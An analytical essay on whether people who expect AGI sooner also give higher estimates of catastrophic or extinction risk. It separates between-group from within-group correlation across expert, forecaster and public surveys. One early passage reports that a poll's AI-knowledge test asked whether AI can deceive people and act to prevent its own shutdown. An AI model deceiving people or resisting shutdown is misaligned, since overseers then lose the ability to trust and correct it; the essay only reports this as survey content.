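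Among the public, knowledge of AI may link forecasts of when AI will arrive with worries about it, as prior thought about the subject may among researchers. In Sweden, people who said they knew more about AI were less likely to belong to the sceptical group. In a YouGov poll of 1,110 Americans in late 2024, 36% of all respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*.

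In a poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge were more likely than others to see the risks as good reasons not to develop expert-level or superhuman systems. This seems to confirm the link between knowledge and worry, but part of the link in this poll comes from how the institute measured knowledge. The test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and anyone who believes it can scores higher and has more reason to be afraid.

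## Differences between groups compared with differences inside them

Americans expect human-level AI sooner than machine learning researchers do, and they also give a higher probability of extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AGI later than AI experts did and gave lower risk estimates. The common claim that short timelines and high risk estimates go together is based on comparisons like these. But they don't show whether, within a group such as machine learning researchers or superforecasters, the people who expect AI sooner also give higher risk estimates.

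### Splitting a covariance in two

Covariance is the top half of the correlation formula, averaged over people. When a sample mixes several groups, its covariance is the sum of two parts:

pooled covariance = average covariance inside the groups + covariance of the groups' averages

In symbols, if group *g* makes up a share *p*<sub>g</sub> of the sample,

cov(*x*, *y*) = Σ *p*<sub>g</sub> cov<sub>g</sub>(*x*, *y*) + Σ *p*<sub>g</sub> (x̄<sub>g</sub> − x̄)(ȳ<sub>g</sub> − ȳ)

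Variances split in the same way, and dividing the pooled covariance by the square root of the two pooled variances gives the pooled correlation.

Suppose two groups of equal size expect AGI in 2040 and 2060 on average, and put the risk of catastrophe at 10% and 2% on average. Inside each group, the standard deviation is 10 years for dates and 4 percentage points for risks, and the two are uncorrelated. The overall averages are 2050 and 6%, so the first group is 10 years earlier and 4 points higher than average, and the second is 10 years later and 4 points lower. Multiplying the date difference by the risk difference gives −40 for each group, so the pooled covariance is −40. Adding the variance inside groups to the variance between them gives 10² + 10² = 200 for dates and 4² + 4² = 32 for risks, so the pooled correlation is −40 / √(200 × 32) = −0.5.

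In the pooled data, early arrival dates are fairly strongly linked to high risk estimates, but within either group, a person's date does not help predict their risk estimate.

Differences between groups can also hide a correlation that exists inside each group. Suppose that inside each group, people who expect AGI earlier give higher risks, with a correlation of −0.5, but the group that expects AGI earlier on average gives lower risks on average. The two patterns can then cancel when the groups are pooled, as in the second case below.

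| | No link inside groups | Link inside groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average dates | 2040 and 2060 | 2045 and 2055 |
| Average risks | 10% and 2% | 2% and 10% |
| Correlation inside each group | 0 | −0.5 |
| Covariance inside groups | 0 | −20 |
| Covariance between groups | −40 | +20 |
| Pooled covariance | −40 | 0 |
| Pooled variances (dates, risks) | 200 and 32 | 125 and 32 |
| **Pooled correlation** | **−0.5** | **0** |

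The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows a mild version of the second case. In 2026, its superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than its experts did but considered a catastrophe about half as likely. Pooling the two groups would therefore slightly obscure any tendency within each group for people who expect AGI earlier to consider a catastrophe more likely.

### The one correlation inside a community

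*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) seems to contain the only published correlation between predicted AGI dates and estimates of existential risk (x-risk) within a single community. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field, answered questions on both subjects in February 2026. The results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers.

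The survey defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, whether or not anyone used it to do so. The median respondent gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, and the middle half of answers ran from 2031 to 2036. For the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, the median was 25%, the mean was 34% and the standard deviation was 24 points.

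The correlation between the AGI year and the risk was −0.25, so people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks. This accounts for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. If two attendees gave different answers to both questions, the one with the earlier date would have the higher risk estimate about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. (This assumes that the answers roughly follow bell curves.)

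The slope shows the size of the relationship more clearly. The survey's summary includes no standard deviation for the AGI dates, but the range of the middle half suggests about 3.7 years. Each additional year before AGI would then go with a risk estimate about 1.6 percentage points lower. On average, someone who expected AGI in 2036 would put the risk about 8 points lower than someone who expected it in 2031. By comparison, the middle half of risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%.

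With 59 respondents, chance alone can produce a correlation of up to 0.26 in either direction. If they were a random sample of the field, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.48 to zero. The result suggests a link but does not establish one, and a few respondents who gave very early dates and very high risks could have produced much of it. Nine respondents put the risk at 70% or more, and the summary gives no rank correlation, which would be less sensitive to extreme answers.

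The deadline in the risk question probably explains little of the correlation. The latest 50% date was 2045, so every respondent gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving 55 years or more before the deadline. It could matter more that the question didn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

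Respondents also interpreted the questions differently, which would make a real link look weaker. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. One respondent would have given a date one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer jobs. If such differences produced a fifth of the variation in each answer, the correlation without them would be about −0.31.

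A second sign of a link in the survey is that respondents who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards putting more of the community's effort into preventing takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards less. But priorities are a poor guide to risk estimates, because people who expect AGI later may think that more of the work can wait.

### A community is also a mixture

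The 59 attendees may not count as a single group for the calculation. Commenters on the survey described several schools of thought about AI risk, including those around MIRI, PauseAI, Anthropic and academic machine learning. One commenter thought the invitations favoured a cluster of views that represents perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers' representative agreed that they had chosen people focused on existential risk, but thought attendees still held a wide range of views.

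Even a small cluster could produce most of the correlation. If a quarter of the attendees gave arrival dates one standard deviation earlier than everyone else's and risk estimates one standard deviation higher, the correlation across all 59 would be −0.16, even with no correlation within either group.

Some schools of thought do differ this much on risk. In Bensinger's 2021 poll, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, MIRI's staff were far more worried than other respondents. The poll didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so it can't show whether the more worried school also expected it sooner.

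Selection could also have weakened the correlation. A commenter on the 2026 survey pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders. This narrows the range of forecast dates, which tends to weaken a correlation.

### What each study offers

When a study compares two groups, the table gives their numbers in the same order as the second column. Correlations use the forecast arrival year, so a negative value means that people who forecast earlier arrival tended to give higher risks.

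| Study | People | Arrival | Risk | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 624 who studied in Asia, 985 elsewhere | 11 years earlier in the Asia group | Extinction: 10% and 5%. "Extremely bad" outcome: 5% and 5% | Group-level gap |
| AI Digest forecasters beside the 2023 researchers | 421 and 2,778 | 50% date: 2030 and 2047 | About a 10% chance or more of an "extremely bad" outcome: 75% and 38% of people | Group-level gap |
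| Tournament, 2022 | About 30 AI experts, 88 superforecasters | AGI by 2100: 87% and 74.8% (5 and 29 people) | Extinction by 2100: 3% and 0.38% | Group-level gap |
| Structured debate, 2023 | 11 concerned, 11 sceptics | Powerful AI by 2100: 88% and 90% | Existential catastrophe by 2100: 20% and 0.12% | Group-level gap |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | Panel of 339 experts and 60 superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100: 2050 and 2047 | Catastrophe by 2100: 5% and 2.4% | Group-level gap |
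| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 | Median 2033 | Median 25% | Individual-level correlation inside one group: −0.25 |
| Public statements | 8 well-known people | 2026 to the 2040s | Almost 0% to 80% | Individual-level rank correlation of −0.43 in a hand-picked list |
| Field's survey, 2025 | 111 AI experts | No expected dates | Agreement with statements | Group-level gaps and pooled correlations between beliefs |
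| Rethink Priorities poll, 2023 | 2,444 American adults | Whether AI will surpass people, but not when | Worry | Individual-level association, with no dates |

No study reports both how expected arrival dates and risk differ between groups and how they correlate within each group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, for example, has no arrival dates for its Harvard audience.

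Comparisons between groups give mixed results. The group that expected AGI sooner was more worried in the tournament and the AI Digest comparison, more worried on only one of two questions in the regional comparison, and less worried on the 2026 panel. In the 2023 debate, the two sides agreed about AI arrival.

### How much the gaps can contribute

Field publishes enough data to calculate how far differences between professions alone would correlate the belief that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers, 9.3% of the sample, rated the first statement 1.12 points below the overall average and the second 1.56 points below it. They contribute 0.093 × 1.12 × 1.56, or about 0.16, to the covariance, and the other professions add about 0.02. Dividing the total, about 0.18, by the product of the two standard deviations,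 1.31 and 1.19, gives a correlation of 0.12.

Field describes the first belief as "highly correlated" with others but gives no figure in the text. If that means at least 0.25, the threshold Field used elsewhere for drawing a link between two beliefs, then about half or more of the correlation comes from differences inside professions. That is some evidence that the link doesn't depend only on which community people belong to, but it is weak because the statement of the first belief mentions worry as well as distance.

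In the tournament, individual extinction estimates varied much more than the group medians did. According to a commenter on the safety leaders' survey, the middle 90% of estimates from superforecasters and domain experts ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. That range covers 5.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.9 for the eightfold gap between the medians of the superforecasters and the AI experts.

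If the risk estimates followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and the two groups were equally large, a gap of that size would account for about 7% of the variation in risk estimates. This limits how much the gap can contribute to a correlation between risks and dates. With two groups, that contribution is the square root of the product of the between-group share of the variation in dates and the between-group share of the variation in risks. Even if everyone within each group gave the same date, making the share for dates 100%, the gap could contribute only √0.07, or about 0.26.

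Differences between groups explain even less within the AI Impacts sample. Grace and colleagues found the same median extinction estimate, 5%, among academics and industry researchers. Respondents from the four publication venues added in 2023 gave an HLMI date within about a quarter of a year of the date from the original two venues. A modest regional gap would add only about 0.03 to a correlation, so almost any correlation in those data would reflect disagreement among people in the same group.

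### How far the common claim holds

Earlier dates for AI arrival go with higher estimates of catastrophic risk much more consistently across groups than among individuals within a group. The typical date and median probability of extinction (or of extinction and disempowerment) are about 2028 and 15% for the American public, 2033 and 25% for the safety leaders, 2046 and 3% for the tournament's AI experts, 2047 and 5% for the 2023 researchers, and 2060 and 0.38% for the tournament's superforecasters. The rank correlation across these five pairs is −0.8, more than three times as strong as the correlation among individuals in the only group where anyone has reported one.

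Averaging produces much of that difference because it cancels out disagreements within each group, removing most of what weakens the correlation across individuals. In the first invented example, the correlation is perfect between the two group averages, −0.5 across the pooled individuals, and zero within each group.

The −0.8 correlation is also fragile. Five groups are too few to rule out chance, and the groups answered different questions in different years. The safety leaders' definition of AGI, which concerns the roles that machines could take over, is closer to FAOL than to HLMI. Using the researchers' FAOL date of 2116 instead of their HLMI date of 2047 changes the correlation to −0.6.

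Communities also differ in many ways besides the dates they forecast. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament results suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, and that people who worry about AI may be more anxious in general. The commenter proposed giving all participants a personality test and recruiting academics from unrelated fields as a third group. If the commenter is right about these traits, experts and superforecasters would give different risk estimates even if they agreed about every date.

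Communities that expect AGI sooner therefore tend to give higher estimates of risk, though some comparisons don't fit this pattern. Within a community, the evidence suggests a weak link in the same direction, but it comes from one survey of 59 people, and its result is close to what chance alone could produce. Anyone who assumes that a colleague who expects AGI early also expects a catastrophe will often be wrong.

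### Analyses that would settle the question

The most useful analysis would use the public answers to the 2023 researcher survey. An analyst could calculate a rank correlation within each region of study, separately for the two question framings, and average the results across regions, weighted by the number of respondents. This would remove the differences between regions. Comparing these averages with the same correlations in the pooled data would show how much those differences contribute.

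The sample is large enough to detect a correlation of −0.25 clearly. The long-run question would give the best test because nearly everyone answered it. If its correlation were close to −0.25 in every region, the claim would hold for individual researchers, but if it were within 0.05 of zero, the claim would mostly describe communities. A correlation around −0.1 would be real but would account for only about 1% of the variation.

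The tournament's follow-up survey would show whether the link exists among superforecasters, but with 78 of them, only a correlation stronger than about 0.22 would be distinguishable from zero. The 2026 panel offers a larger test, if the institute matches each person's AGI forecast from the eighth survey with their catastrophe estimate from the ninth. Pooling the superforecasters and the four expert professions could hide a link, so the correlation is best calculated separately for each group. LessWrong's 2023 survey would test the link within another single community, although its risk question covers every kind of catastrophe.

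A rank correlation on the existing answers to the safety leaders' survey would show whether a few extreme respondents produced the correlation of −0.25. If the organisers know each respondent's school of thought, they could also measure how much of the correlation comes from differences between schools. The answers also include the year by which 48 respondents gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving. Two people can both give AGI a 50% chance by 2033 while one sees a much larger chance by 2028, and people who see a larger early chance may worry most.

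## How the estimates moved from 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2024, machine learning researchers' combined 50% date for HLMI came forward by 19 years, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similar doubled. The date had come forward by 14 years before the median risk estimate changed, and AI Impacts surveyed a different sample of researchers each time, so the two shifts may not mean that researchers became more worried as HLMI seemed closer.

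### The researcher surveys year by year

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes of all four surveys. The table lists them beside the main results. A dash marks a figure missing from that survey's published summaries.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Publication venues sampled | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
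| 50% date for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Years from survey to that date | 45 | 38 | 24 | 18 |
| 50% date for FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median, "extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| Median, extinction or disempowerment, general wording | No such question | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Mean, same wording | No such question | – | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Want society to give safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% | 72% |

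The familiar series of risk medians (5%, 5%, 5%, 10%) combines answers to two questions. In 2016 researchers answered only the long-run question, which assumes HLMI. AI Impacts added the general wording and the loss-of-control wording in 2022, and the 100-year wording in 2023. Only three of the four surveys therefore include the general wording.

The 2022 date also depends on the source. Grace and colleagues give 2060, while Portfolio, reporting on the newest paper, gives 2059, so the date moved either 13 or 12 years earlier in 2023. Adding four venues to the survey explains almost none of that change, because authors from those venues gave nearly the same date as authors from the original two.

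Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI arrival date moved one year earlier, while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. From 2022 onwards both dates moved earlier, FAOL by 48 years and then by another 18. FAOL dates are less reliable because few people answered and the 50% point is so far ahead that it depends heavily on the curve the analyst fits.

### Dates and worry moved in different years

The largest change in timelines came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for many milestones besides HLMI also changed. AI Impacts reports that the expected date for fully automating the work of AI researchers moved 25 years earlier, and that the expected wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by more than half, which put it at around 2030.

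Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years closer, but estimates of the danger did not rise. The median stayed at 5% for the general wording and 10% for the loss-of-control wording. On the long-run question, concern seems to have fallen. According to AI Impacts, 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance in 2022, and 38% did in 2023. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, although the wider range of venues in 2023 may have contributed.

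McAleese roughly guesses that each year of preparation removes about one percentage point of risk. If researchers had reasoned that way, the 13-year fall in their forecasts of AI arrival would have raised their average risk estimate by about 13 points.

In the 14 months to December 2024, the forecast date for HLMI moved five years earlier and the mean risk estimate on the general wording rose by 2.1 points, or about 0.4 points for each year the date moved. Among the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, each year earlier in the expected AGI date went with a risk estimate about 1.6 points higher. If that pattern had held for the field, the five-year shift would have come with a rise of eight points. The two figures measure different things, however, since the first compares a whole field at two times and the second compares individuals at one time.

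The share of respondents who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose by 20 points between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast HLMI date hardly moved, and by only one point when that date fell by 13 years. Portfolio reports that in 2024 respondents split almost evenly over which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years: 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, so a small group may have become more worried while most people's views stayed the same.

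### A median that sits on round numbers

According to the 2023 paper, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI Impacts Survey*, the team fitted gamma distributions, a type of smooth curve, to the answers about HLMI. The combined date can therefore shift by a year or a month, whereas the median risk tends to stay at 5% until it jumps to 10%.

The 2023 survey nearly showed that jump. Of the 1,321 people who answered the general wording, 47% gave at least 10%. If about 40 more of them had done so, the median would have doubled a year earlier, at the same time as the 13-year fall in the HLMI date. The two changes would then have looked closely connected.

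The 2024 median only just reached 10%. Across all three wordings, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, so the median would have dropped below 10% if between 8 and 23 of those people had answered below 10%. The next table compares three measures of the same change.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, general wording | 5% | 10% | Doubled |
| Mean, general wording | 16.2% | 18.3% | Up by about an eighth |
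| Share giving at least 10%, all three wordings | About 47% | 51% | Up by 4 or 5 points |

The 47% in the last row is the average of the results from the three wordings, weighted by the share of respondents who received each. With samples of this size, the rise to 51% is probably more than chance.

The rise in the mean is less certain. The answers plausibly have a standard deviation of about 23 points, since most of them run from 0% to 70%. If so, and if about half of the 2024 respondents received the general wording, chance would often produce differences of up to about 2 points between the two means, nearly the whole observed rise of 2.1 points. A slightly different mix of respondents could also explain the rise. The response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and replacing one respondent in twenty with someone who answers 58% would raise the mean by 2.1 points.

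A median can also stay the same across surveys even though respondents are evenly divided. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, reports that 26% of respondents judged the argument for an intelligence explosion "quite unlikely" to be correct, 24% "unlikely", 21% "about even", 17% "likely" and 12% "quite likely". Half of the respondents therefore chose an answer below "about even", and the median fell almost exactly on the lower edge of that band. If a few respondents had answered differently, the 2016 median would have been "unlikely", and the takeoff medians would have shown a rise by 2022 instead of no change.

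### Why four surveys can't establish a correlation

Treating each survey as a single observation and ignoring the change of question after 2016 gives a correlation of *r* = −0.74 between the HLMI date and the median risk, an apparently strong tendency for earlier dates to go with higher risk. With four observations, however, chance alone can produce a correlation as strong as 0.95 in either direction. Even if the four risk medians had all been different and every earlier date had come with a higher median, four pairs of unrelated numbers would fall into perfect order, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve.

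The −0.74 correlation also depends entirely on the 2024 survey. The median risk estimate is 5% in every other survey, and a correlation can't be calculated when one variable never changes.

More surveys would be of limited help, because any two quantities that drift over the same decade will correlate. AI systems became more capable, journalists wrote more about them and the field grew. Each of these changes could shift timelines or risk estimates without either belief affecting the other. Averages can also stay the same while the relationship between the two beliefs changes across individuals. Suppose in one survey the half of respondents with earlier dates and the half with later dates both put the risk at 16% on average. In the next survey, the early half averages 22% and the late half 10%. The overall average is still 16%, but people with earlier dates are now more worried than people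 with later dates.

The size of the shift also depends on whether an analyst counts in calendar years or in years from the survey. Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved by only one year, but the time left until that date shrank by seven. Someone who thinks safety depends on the time left to prepare should have become more worried, even if the date had not moved.

Sarma and colleagues describe a "moving horizon bias", in which forecasters put AGI roughly 15 to 25 years away whenever they are asked. They caution that the evidence comes from a limited dataset. The researcher surveys don't fit the pattern well, since the expected wait was 45 years in 2016 and 38 in 2022, but the two latest values, 24 and 18, fall inside the range. If the wait now stays at 18 years, a survey in late 2026 would give a date of 2044, two years later than in 2024, even though researchers felt just as close to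 HLMI as before.

### Asking the same people again

When a survey returns to the same respondents, a change in the answers can't come from a change in who was invited. Such a survey can also show whether the people who came to expect AI sooner were the ones who became more worried about catastrophe. Comparing each person's answers with their earlier ones removes the effect of lasting traits, such as a tendency to give high probabilities for every disaster.

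In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues ran the only follow-up in the researcher series that went back to earlier respondents. They contacted people who had answered the 2016 survey and also recruited new respondents. Among those who answered both times, the combined 50% date moved 14 years later, from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, probably because so few people took part twice. The new respondents had similar views to the 2016 sample.

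AI Impacts notes that the median probability given to an extremely bad long-run outcome was 2% in the 2019 survey, against 5% in 2016 and 2022, on similar but not identical questions. Later dates and lower risk would fit the usual expectation, but the 2% and 5% figures don't come from a matched comparison. Nobody appears to have published whether the people who changed their forecast dates also changed their view of long-run outcomes.

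The small number of returning respondents would make that hard to answer anyway, because a change between two surveys contains the noise of both. Suppose people's real change in dates has a standard deviation of 10 years, and careless or inconsistent answering adds errors of 10 years to each survey. The variance of the measured change is then 100 + 100 + 100 = 300, and only a third of it is real. If risk estimates are equally noisy, a true correlation of −0.5 between the changes shrinks to

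−0.5 × √(1/3) × √(1/3) ≈ −0.17

An analyst would need about 140 people who answered both surveys to distinguish this from zero. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has enough members, so the Forecasting Research Institute could run the test if it asked them both its AGI question and its catastrophe question again.

### Metaculus and the most recent changes

The AI Impacts series ends in December 2024, and Portfolio notes that the data were more than 18 months old when the team published them. The forecasting website Metaculus has a more continuous record for the period since then. Its users predict when AGI will arrive and can revise their predictions at any time, and the site combines these into a community forecast. Between late 2025 and July 2026, the community's AGI dates moved later, whereas the researchers' dates had moved earlier in each survey.

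Metaculus asks about extinction separately from AGI dates. Comparing the two community forecasts over the same months would be a poor test of whether timelines affect worry, because a small change in AGI dates should barely affect the chance of extinction by 2100. For example, a forecaster might expect AGI in 2031, put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%, and think each year with AGI adds the same small risk. Moving the AGI date to 2033 would shorten the period of danger from 69 years to 67 and lower the estimate to about 0.97%. The extinction forecast could therefore stay constant whether or not forecasters connect the two questions.

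The answers may also come from different people. A user can forecast AGI without forecasting extinction, so new users can move one community forecast without moving the other. Incentives differ too, because forecasters can eventually earn a good score for a correct AGI date but would not be alive to earn one for correctly predicting extinction. Those who care about their scores therefore have a reason to give extinction a probability close to zero, whatever they believe about AGI.

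Metaculus stores each user's forecasts with the time they made them, so its staff could calculate the rank correlation between AGI dates and extinction forecasts among users who answered both questions. They could do this for a fixed day in 2025 and again in July 2026, and check whether users who moved their AGI dates later also lowered their extinction forecasts.

### Whether anyone has measured the link twice

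A correlation is stable if it stays about the same size when researchers measure it in the same population at different times. Nobody seems to have published an individual-level correlation between arrival dates and catastrophe estimates for two different years. The only one available for a single community, −0.25 among the safety leaders, comes from February 2026.

Experts gave earlier AGI dates than superforecasters in 2022 but not in 2026. This reversal between groups doesn't show whether the link between individuals' forecasts changed.

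The AI Impacts surveys could provide a proper test of whether the correlation has changed. For HLMI dates and the general extinction question, the 2023 and 2024 samples are large enough to detect a change of about 0.11 or more. The 2022 sample is much smaller, so comparing it with 2023 would miss any change below about 0.2. The long-run question is better for comparing 2022 with 2023, since a change of about 0.12 should be detectable.

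A comparison of 2022 with 2023 should include only researchers who published at NeurIPS or ICML. It should compare slopes as well as correlations, because the correlation could change just from researchers' forecast dates becoming more alike. LessWrong's surveys for the same two years could detect only a change in correlation of more than about 0.2.
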